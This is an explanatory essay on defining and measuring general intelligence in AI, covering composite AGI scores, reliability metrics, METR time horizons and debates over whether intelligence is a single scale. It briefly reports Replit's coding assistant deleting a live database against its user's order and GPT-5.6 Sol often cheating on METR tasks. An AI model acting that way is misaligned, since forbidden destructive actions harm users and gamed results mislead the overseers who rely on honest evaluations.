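Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, which would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total.

On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are now well behind the best models. Newer models would probably score somewhat higher on reasoning. GPT-5 scored zero on "adaptation" (working out unstated sorting rules from feedback), but GPT-6.2 works out the rules of whole games in ARC-AGI-3.

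Memory is harder to guess, partly because people disagree about what should count. Developers often make up for a model's poor memory by giving it a very long text or letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" that mask a missing ability. Someone who cares only about results would have to give full marks to any substitute that works as well as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that long texts are expensive to process and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated material. Both sides can test this claim because it is about performance.

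### What an average hides

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Suppose one system scores 50% on each of two abilities, and another scores 100% on one and 0% on the other. Both average 50%. The geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, is 50% for the first system and 0% for the second. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean is zero however well it does at the other nine abilities.

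Fourati actually reports 16% for GPT-5, because the calculation replaces every score of zero with one millionth of full marks to avoid numerical problems. The result depends heavily on that choice, and a replacement a thousand times smaller would lower it to about 8%.

Both averages belong to a family of means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Setting *p* to 1 gives the plain average, and as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. By this combined measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%, against plain averages of 27% and 58%. (The 58% is a point higher than the total in the table above.)

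A small improvement in the weakest ability can raise the geometric mean much more than the plain average. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0% to 30% of full marks and its other scores stayed the same, its plain average would rise from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%.

Fourati supports the combined measure by noting that GPT-5 scored roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because ARC-AGI-2 tests only one kind of reasoning. GPT-6.2's high score on it, for example, doesn't show whether the model can remember a conversation from last week.

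The better argument is that some abilities are bottlenecks. A secretary who forgot everything overnight could not run an office, however well she wrote. But not every missing ability is a bottleneck. A blind professor would score close to zero for visual processing, so the geometric mean would rate her as having almost no general intelligence, which is absurd. The plain average would lower her score by ten points, and perhaps a few more for visual memory. So the geometric mean makes sense only for abilities that a person or machine can't work around. Those abilities vary with the task, which is another reason to look at the profile.

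### Google DeepMind's comparison with people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's framework, which divides cognition into ten faculties and has no overall score. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

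Burnell and colleagues propose three steps:

1. Test the AI system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty, ideally with private questions and independent checks.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

They expect a system that falls below the human median in any faculty to struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many situations.

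If the ten scores were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would beat the median in all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so more would pass, but many capable adults would still fall short in at least one. A system could therefore fail this test and still be as broadly competent as many of the people in the sample.

The paper's profiles are of imaginary systems, so the framework does not yet show how any real one compares. Burnell and colleagues also report large gaps in the available tests, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

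### Legs, calculators and companies

What someone can achieve depends on much more than her mind. A roofer who loses a leg may no longer be able to do her job or run for a bus. She can achieve fewer goals in fewer situations, but nobody thinks she has become less intelligent. A company can build an airliner, which none of its employees could do alone, but this is partly because it has factories, money and thousands of people to do the physical work. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, the roofer's leg and the company's factories seem to be part of their intelligence.

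Counting a system's body and hardware as part of its intelligence makes its success harder to explain. When a warehouse robot improves after an upgrade, its owner may want to know whether it has better grippers, a faster processor or better plans. Saying only that the robot has become "more intelligent" doesn't tell her which, because the term could cover all three.

The best reply is that only the choice of actions should count toward intelligence. Legg and Hutter quote John McCarthy's later definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Nick Bostrom similarly uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Legg and Hutter's formula fits this reading better than their one-sentence definition does. In the formula, an agent is only a rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. Everything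 else, including the roofer's legs, can be part of the environment. The accident then changes her environment but not her rule for choosing. Her score stays the same because it already covers every environment, including those in which she has one leg.

For companies, the reply is that a fair comparison would give a company's managers and a single employee the same information, budget and legal powers, and then test who makes better decisions. This removes the advantage of the company's factories and bank balance. The managers may still do better, because they know different things and can catch one another's mistakes. A defender of the view can accept that such a group is more intelligent than its members.

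Tools are a harder case because they can do some of the thinking. Burnell and colleagues want to judge an AI system together with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and customers use the whole system. They admit that this is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. A test of memory for historical events also becomes a test of web search if the system can go online. Giving the human sample the same tools makes the comparison fair, but the test then measures how well the people and the system use them. GPT-6's results on tax returns differed greatly depending on whether it had a program to debug, and the two results measure the competence of two different systems.

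Researchers also disagree about how to treat speed. Hendrycks and colleagues give it ten points. Burnell and colleagues measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they stress that a self-driving car has to spot hazards quickly. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't penalize thinking time, because the agent and the environment take turns and the environment doesn't change until the agent acts.

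Legg and Hutter leave limits on computing power out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if such limits are unavoidable, the definition needn't mention them, and that if a new kind of computer removed them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that we wouldn't call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

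The example of the rat shows that economy doesn't add to intelligence when performance is equal. But speed often affects performance, since traffic keeps moving while a driver thinks. The formula also penalizes trial and error only when it takes place through actions. A burglar who tries a million keys in a lock loses time that he could have spent collecting rewards. If he could test them all in his head between one move and the next, he would lose nothing, although he might have done just as much work.

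The reply about choosing actions deals well with the examples of legs and factories, but it narrows the original view. Intelligence becomes how well a system chooses with a given body, set of tools and amount of time, rather than whatever it can achieve. Anyone who compares the intelligence of two systems in this sense has to specify what each had to work with. Those who want a word for everything a system can do, by whatever means, could use "capabilities", as the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna has proposed.

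## The view that intelligence requires few mistakes

Some people won't call a system intelligent if it makes silly mistakes, however much else it can do. When a chatbot writes that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, they doubt everything else it has explained.

They have a point, because easy tasks are often parts of hard ones. If an engineer explained why a bridge stays up but couldn't say whether a loaded lorry weighs more than an empty one, we would suspect that she had memorised the explanation. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture. Changes too small for a person to see could make the programs give the wrong label. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes a passage in which Goodfellow and colleagues compare the programs to a "Potemkin village", a row of house fronts that fools visitors as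 long as they stay on the usual road.

Mistakes also matter because a system that gives many answers can get one right by luck. Suppose a system lists a hundred possible diagnoses and a doctor uses medical training to identify the right one. If a system can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, someone else has to supply the judgement, which is a large part of what we mean by intelligence.

We also judge people by how few mistakes they make when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, we wouldn't consider a pilot good if they landed well on only nine flights out of ten.

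### Five kinds of reliability

"Few mistakes" can mean several things, and a system can have some of them without the others.

| | What it means | How an airline's refund assistant could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Getting the answer right | It refuses refunds that the rules allow |
| Consistency | Getting the same result on repeated tries | It approves a request, then refuses an identical one |
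| Robustness to rewording | Getting the same result however someone puts the request | It understands "cancel my booking" but not "I can't fly any more" |
| Knowing when one may be wrong | Being less sure of wrong answers than of right ones | It is as sure of its wrong refusals as of its right ones |
| Common sense | Taking account of what everyone takes for granted | It refunds the ticket of a passenger who is already on the plane |

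In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) offer ways to measure most of these in AI agents, systems that take actions such as browsing the web or changing a booking. To measure consistency, they repeat each task several times, find the fraction *p* of tries that succeed, and calculate (2*p* − 1)². A system that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Four successes in five tries give 0.36, and three in five give 0.04.

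Two systems with 60% accuracy can therefore differ greatly. If one solves the same 60% of tasks every time, its users can learn which tasks not to give it. If the other has a 60% chance of solving each task, its users can never be sure that it will solve a given task.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing a system's accuracy on reworded requests by its accuracy on the originals. Testing whether a system knows when it may be wrong takes two measurements, calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated system's confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. A system discriminates well if it is usually surer of its right answers than of its wrong ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which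 days to take an umbrella.

Common sense is the hardest to test because it concerns things people don't think to include in instructions. A robot that waters the garden during a thunderstorm because its owner asked it to water every evening is following instructions accurately and consistently, but it lacks common sense. Part of common sense is close to what the psychologist Keith Stanovich calls rationality, which he distinguishes from the abilities that intelligence tests measure.

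None of the five reflects how much damage a mistake does. Rabanser and colleagues measure that damage separately and keep it out of their overall score so that averaging doesn't obscure a rare disaster. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database after its user had forbidden it to.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a system gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. Most people would never notice this error rate in conversation, but the system would make at least one mistake in most 100-step jobs, because its chance of getting every step right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of finishing such a job without a mistake, it would need an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps.

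Repeated tries produce an equally large gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time. A system with a 70% chance of success on each independent try will succeed at least once in five tries 99.8% of the time, but will succeed on all five only 17% of the time. The higher figure applies to someone who needs only one good answer and can recognise it, while the lower figure applies to someone who needs the job done every day of the working week.

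In practice, repeated tries at the same task are seldom independent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and got mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every try at every task, at least one of five tries would succeed on 97% of tasks, and all five would succeed on 3%. If it had an even chance only on the mixed third, the figures would be 66% and 34%. So trying again helps less than the first calculation suggests, and one success is better evidence that the next try will succeed.

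The calculation for 100 steps also assumes that nobody corrects any mistakes. If the system notices and repairs nine out of ten of its own mistakes, its rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step. Its chance of finishing correctly then rises from 37% to 90%, the same improvement as if it had made only a tenth as many mistakes.

### Why proofs can come from an unreliable solver

Nobody thinks a mathematician is less intelligent because she discards failed attempts at a proof. Suppose a program finds a correct proof in only 1% of its tries, and a checker such as Lean rejects all the others. After 500 independent tries, the chance that it has found a proof is above 99%, and any proof Lean accepts is correct. The failures use computing time but mislead no one. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because Lean only checks whether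 the proof establishes the statement as written.

This depends on having an extremely good checker. Suppose a solver makes 10,000 attempts at a proof and 100 are right. A checker that lets through 1% of wrong proofs would accept 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones along with the 100 right ones, so about half of what it accepts would be wrong. That checker is too unreliable for a solver that usually fails, though it would be fine for one that is usually right.

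There is often no way to check advice when it is given. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to sign a lease may not learn for years whether the answer was good, and can't go back and try the other choice. They could ask five times and follow the majority. If there are only two possible answers and each try has an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 84% of the time. But this doesn't correct a mistake the chatbot makes every time, such as misunderstanding the local law.

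How much an AI's mistakes matter depends largely on whether someone checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it works alone. They think this difference explains why programmers widely adopted AI coding tools while the tools still made many mistakes.

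### What the measurements show

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves searching the web and working with files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers found mistakes in 24 of them. Removing those tasks made many models look much better calibrated, because a model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

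Each model tried every task five times under the same conditions. It also got five rewordings of each task, and in some runs the researchers made its tools fail a fifth of the time. After finishing, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. Overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models coped well with broken tools, but several did noticeably worse when someone reworded the request. Models became a good deal better at estimating how often they would succeed (calibration), especially Anthropic's Claude models. Their ability to tell which tasks they would fail (discrimination) did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models.

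The results for consistency are harder to interpret because a system that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. If a model goes from no successes in five tries at a task to three, its consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0.04, although its users are better off. This may partly explain why small models often scored as well as large ones or better, but it can't explain the weak discrimination. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best available.

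Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models make the same mistakes every time. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another:

error = bias² + variance

For example, if a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a model that is right on 70% of tries has an average score of 0.7. Its bias is 0.3, so its squared bias is 0.09. Adding the variance of 0.21 gives a total error of 0.30, so inconsistency accounts for 70% of the error. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would have a much larger error, none of it from inconsistency.

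On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, inconsistency made up a larger share of models' errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues also found that longer answers to the same question were more inconsistent, though about equally accurate, which suggests that the pattern isn't due only to harder questions taking longer. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more consistent than the smaller ones' on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest questions, where the trend was noisy.

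Averaging several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. This helps when a question can be asked many times, but an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file usually can't undo the action and average over the alternatives. The experiments used models from 2025, so the exact figures are out of date.

METR's results show how much a demand for reliability shortens the jobs a system can do. They use the *time horizon*, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR times human experts on software tasks and fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is four in five. Metavert's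 *METR Benchmarking* lists the estimates:

| Model (2025–26) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, so which model looks better depends on how reliable it has to be. However, the estimates are too uncertain to rank the two models, as the likely range for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about 5 to 61 hours.

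Even at 80% reliability, one task in five fails. METR gives no 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks. If METR's fitted curve held at 99%, Claude Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of about 20 seconds and Mythos Preview one of about three and a half minutes. But the curve is probably the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that a systematic error in them could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but would hardly change how fast horizons are growing.

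METR's tasks suit machines in one respect, since a program can score the results, but such programs are weaker checkers than Lean. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers found that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure sound.

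In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One task was to design a new test for AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

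Results from ordinary office work are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons estimated from METR's trend with those OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. The METR-based figures are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap reflects missing skills or background knowledge rather than carelessness. Still, deciding whether to leave an AI alone with a job requires looking at both its successes and its failures on that kind of job.

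### Competence and performance

Whether a mistake shows that a system lacks some ability depends partly on what caused the mistake. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, which is her knowledge of her language, from her performance, which is what she says on a given occasion. Someone who loses track of a long sentence because she is tired or distracted still knows the grammar of her language.

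The distinction between performance and competence applies to machines too. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers should give people and machines similar constraints before they conclude that one has an ability the other lacks. A machine may fail because it has run out of space to write in, or because it can't see the picture clearly.

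The measurements by Hägele and colleagues help distinguish inconsistent errors from repeated ones. If a model answers a hard question correctly on 21 of 30 tries, and guessing can't explain the successes, it is able to answer the question, and something went wrong on the other nine tries. If it gives the same wrong answer all 30 times, it probably lacks the knowledge or has misread the question.

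The distinction is easy to abuse, because a system's defenders can explain away any failure by saying that the system had the ability to succeed. To be taken seriously, they should say what got in the way and predict that the system will succeed once that obstacle is removed. If the system ran short of space, for example, more space should help. If nothing helps, a lack of ability becomes the better explanation.

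When a system makes a mistake, pointing to its general competence can defend the claim that it is good at abstract reasoning, but not the claim that people can rely on it. A patient who has taken the wrong dose because of the system's mistake is not helped by the fact that it usually calculates doses correctly.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a much-discussed paper from Apple, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to infer a missing ability from mistakes. They tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is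 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten.

Ordinary language models did at least as well as reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, but worse on harder ones. Both kinds of model failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Telling them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning did not generalize beyond a certain level of complexity.

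Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later explained that he had meant it as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but one of its objections was right. In another of the puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river by boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve versions with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution.

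Lawsen also objected that the models ran out of space, but this can explain only their failures on the largest towers. A tower of fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves. If each move takes about ten tokens (the fragments of text that a model writes one at a time), the full list needs over 300,000 tokens, and Apple's limit was 64,000. But the list for ten discs needs only about 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at that size.

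The buildup of small errors explains those failures better. Suppose a model makes the right move 99% of the time, whatever the size of the tower.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

On a graph, this would look like a sudden collapse of reasoning, even though the model would be just as good at choosing a move with ten discs as with three. It would also explain why telling the models the method didn't help, since a model that knows the method can still make a mistake when applying it a thousand times.

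The calculation doesn't explain everything that Apple found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the five-disc tower, but it failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had probably seen few examples of that puzzle in training. If so, some of its skill at the tower came from memory, and its failure at the river puzzle is real evidence of weak abstract reasoning. The calculation also doesn't explain why the amount of working shrank.

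Later experiments support both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that reasoning models could solve river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. But the models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when the researchers let them solve the tower in stages. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues gave a language model the method and asked for one move at a time, with several copies voting on each move. The system solved a tower of 20 discs in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

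Lawsen had also asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, and they wrote it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, was unimpressed by defences of this kind, since such programs are easy to find on the web. He accepted that people also make mistakes with large towers, but argued that a machine should do better because we built computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably. That is a reasonable expectation, but if a machine knows the method and makes a mistake on move 400, it has failed to carry out the method reliably, and we still don't know whether it could have worked out the method for itself.

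### Optical illusions and other blind spots

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that a bizarre mistake doesn't by itself show a lack of general intelligence, which they understand much as the competence view does. They reject the idea that all minds can be ranked on a single scale, where a mistake no human would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, would rank a machine below us. A machine that recognises objects by a different method should make different mistakes, so the mistake reveals only a blind spot. People have blind spots too, and nobody concludes that we are stupid because we fall for optical illusions.

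They support this with a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who examined pictures altered to fool classifiers. The alterations contained patterns that people can't see but that help to tell one kind of object from another, and the classifiers were responding to these patterns consistently. So Goodfellow and colleagues were right that the classifiers had not learned our concepts, but they underestimated how useful the learned patterns were.

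A mistake is stronger evidence that a system lacks an ability when systems that have the ability rarely make it. Suppose people who are good at algebra get an easy sum wrong 5% of the time, and people who are bad at it do so 50% of the time. If we start out undecided about someone, one wrong sum raises the chance that she is bad at algebra from 50% to 91%. But suppose machines that are good at algebra get such sums wrong 40% of the time, and machines that are bad at it do so 50% of the time. The same mistake then raises the chance only to 56%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a mistake can justify a critic's conclusion about a person without justifying the same conclusion about a machine.

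A critic has two good answers to Chilson and Schwitzgebel. The first is that their claim covers only a single failure or a small range of failures. Each failure may be just a blind spot, but a system that fails at many unrelated easy things can't achieve many kinds of goals, so by their own definition it has less general intelligence.

The other answer is that people can find out about their illusions and allow for them. Two lines may look unequal, but we can measure them and trust the ruler instead of our eyes. A blind spot does much less harm to someone who knows where it is. On this point, the measurements by Rabanser and colleagues support the critic. On τ-bench, most models' confidence did not indicate which answers were right, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than chance.

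## The view that there is no single thing called intelligence

A guide dog can lead someone across a busy road, and a chatbot can explain a contract. It seems pointless to ask which is more intelligent, because they are good at such different things. Some philosophers and computer scientists think the question "how intelligent is it?" is usually pointless for the same reason, and that we should instead ask what a system can do.

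### The argument against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, but deny that anyone can sum it up in one number without making arbitrary choices. Someone has to list the kinds of task that count, measure a system on each, and decide how much weight each deserves. They argue that for any way of doing this, another that is about as plausible will give the same system a very different score.

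Even the list of tasks involves a choice. A pocket calculator scores higher on a list that counts addition, subtraction, multiplication and division separately than on one that counts arithmetic as a single task. It is also unclear whether the list should include seeing, grasping objects and responding to other people's emotions. Leaving them out ignores a large part of what minds do, but there is no obvious reason to think they use the same ability as solving word puzzles.

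The weights matter too, as they do in Legg and Hutter's formula. Here are some invented scores out of ten:

| | Language | Physical tasks | Average with equal weights | Average if physical tasks count for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Chatbot controlling a robot | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Adult | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 8.6 |

A small change in the weights puts the dog above the chatbot. The adult stays above the chatbot unless language counts for more than 87.5% of the total, and she stays above the dog whatever the weights because she is better at both. So some comparisons depend much more on the weights than others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this, since they grant that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Their argument is strongest when each of two systems is much better than the other at something important, as people and AI systems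 often are.

Human abilities could be the standard for what belongs on the list, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why we shouldn't use the abilities of apes, which presumably have general intelligence too. People can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most of our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea. An employer can still reasonably test for the tasks she needs done, and her choice of tasks is arbitrary only if she claims to have measured intelligence itself.

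Some people go further and reject comparisons between different kinds of mind. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls this position pluralism and contrasts it with realism, the belief in a single capacity that all intelligent systems have to some degree. One of its examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions. In a forest, steering by landmarks works better. A realist would say that both methods solve the problem of finding a route, while a strict pluralist would deny that the ant and a forest animal face the same problem.

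That seems too strong, because we could put an ant and a small robot in the same desert and see which gets home. Oldenburg and colleagues also point out that if a mind counts as intelligent whenever it suits its own surroundings, as strict pluralism holds, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word becomes uninformative. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this problem because they allow comparisons on particular tasks and object only to combining the results into one score.

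### Crane: "intelligent" as a verdict

The philosopher Tim Crane rejects the scale for a different reason. Interviewed by Arnold (2026) in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, he argues that "intelligent", like "moral" or "rational", is a word for evaluating what people do. We can think or act intelligently or unintelligently, but intelligence is not a hidden thing in the mind that scientists could discover and then build into a computer. Psychologists can study memory, reasoning and other capacities, and once they have done so, no further question remains about the nature of intelligence.

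Crane supports this with the example of someone who is poor at mathematics but very good at understanding other people. We call that skill emotional intelligence, and whether that description is right depends on the situation. He thinks people who use "intelligence" for whatever IQ tests measure are just choosing a narrow meaning.

According to the interview's subtitle, arguments about intelligence "hide other arguments we should be having". For example, two teachers who disagree about whether a chatbot is intelligent may really disagree about whether it should mark exams. They could agree about which essays it marks well and still disagree about how strong a claim pupils have to a human reader, which a definition of "intelligent" would not settle.

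Crane is probably right that the word "intelligence" expresses a verdict, but verdicts can rest on things we can measure. "Good" is an evaluative word, but we can still test whether one knife is better than another for cutting bread. He also concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence, which doesn't follow. Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. We could check whether a system meets that definition one domain at a time, without a single scale.

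### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists, as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun said on a podcast that the concept makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialized. He gave the example of chess, which humans play badly compared with machines because they can't remember and search enough possible moves. *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (Sullivan, 2025) quotes his explanation of why we don't notice our limits: "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but there are many we can't imagine.

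Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent, but argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that human brains and large AI models come close to this. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented it at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

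LeCun answered a few months later as a co-author of Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They doubt that brains can learn anything computable even in theory, and think it would matter little if they could, because real people have limited time, memory and attention. Once we say what "general" means, most of the disagreement goes away:

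| Are people "general" if the word means... | LeCun and co-authors | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| good at every possible problem? | No | No |
| able to learn anything computable, with unlimited time, memory and data? | No | Roughly, yes |
| able to learn a wide range of useful things in a lifetime? | Yes, but "general" is the wrong word | Yes |

They disagree about what people could learn with unlimited resources, but that has little bearing on how capable anyone is, since even a cheap laptop could run any learning program if it had unlimited memory and time. Their disagreement about what people can learn in practice is mainly over the word "general". Sullivan reports the common objection that people are generalists at least in comparison with calculators, which is compatible with LeCun's view.

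LeCun also does not share Crane's view that intelligence has no nature to discover. In the podcast he described it as predicting the consequences of actions and using the predictions to plan. In 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, LeCun suggested that current language models are not intelligent because intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". This is close to the view that intelligence is abstract reasoning and learning, though he rejects the word "general".

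### "No free lunch"

Hassabis concedes the "no free lunch" theorem, and Goldfeder and colleagues rely on it. Suppose each of four cards has a red or a black back, and a player who has seen that the first three are red has to guess the colour of the fourth. Of the 16 ways to colour four cards, two fit what the player has seen, one with a red fourth card and one with a black. If all 16 are equally likely, the player has an even chance of being right, and no way of learning from the first three cards can improve on that.

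The theorem extends this to every learner. If we give all possible patterns equal weight, all learners are equally accurate on average about cases they haven't seen. A learner that beats chance on some patterns must do worse than chance on others.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a larger example, in which an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The rule leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, and most of us would expect it to leave 0 unchanged too. But about 288 quintillion rules fit these three observations, and as many of them turn 0 into 9, or into any other number in the range, as leave it unchanged.

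Evolution can't avoid this problem. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a huge population of creatures, each born with one rule, in which every possible rule is equally common. Each day the creatures face a number, and those whose rule gives the wrong answer for it die. Those that survive the first three days have only a one in 19 chance of surviving a new number on the fourth. Evolution can produce good learners only if some rules were more common than others to begin with.

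In the real world, some patterns are much more common than others. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says the theorem's assumption "seems absurd when applied to any real world situations". Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* how rare such patterns are among all possible data. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in a million strings of 0s and 1s of a given length can be produced by a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string. Most real data, such as the labels in a collection of photographs, are among these rare strings and compress by much more than 21 bits.

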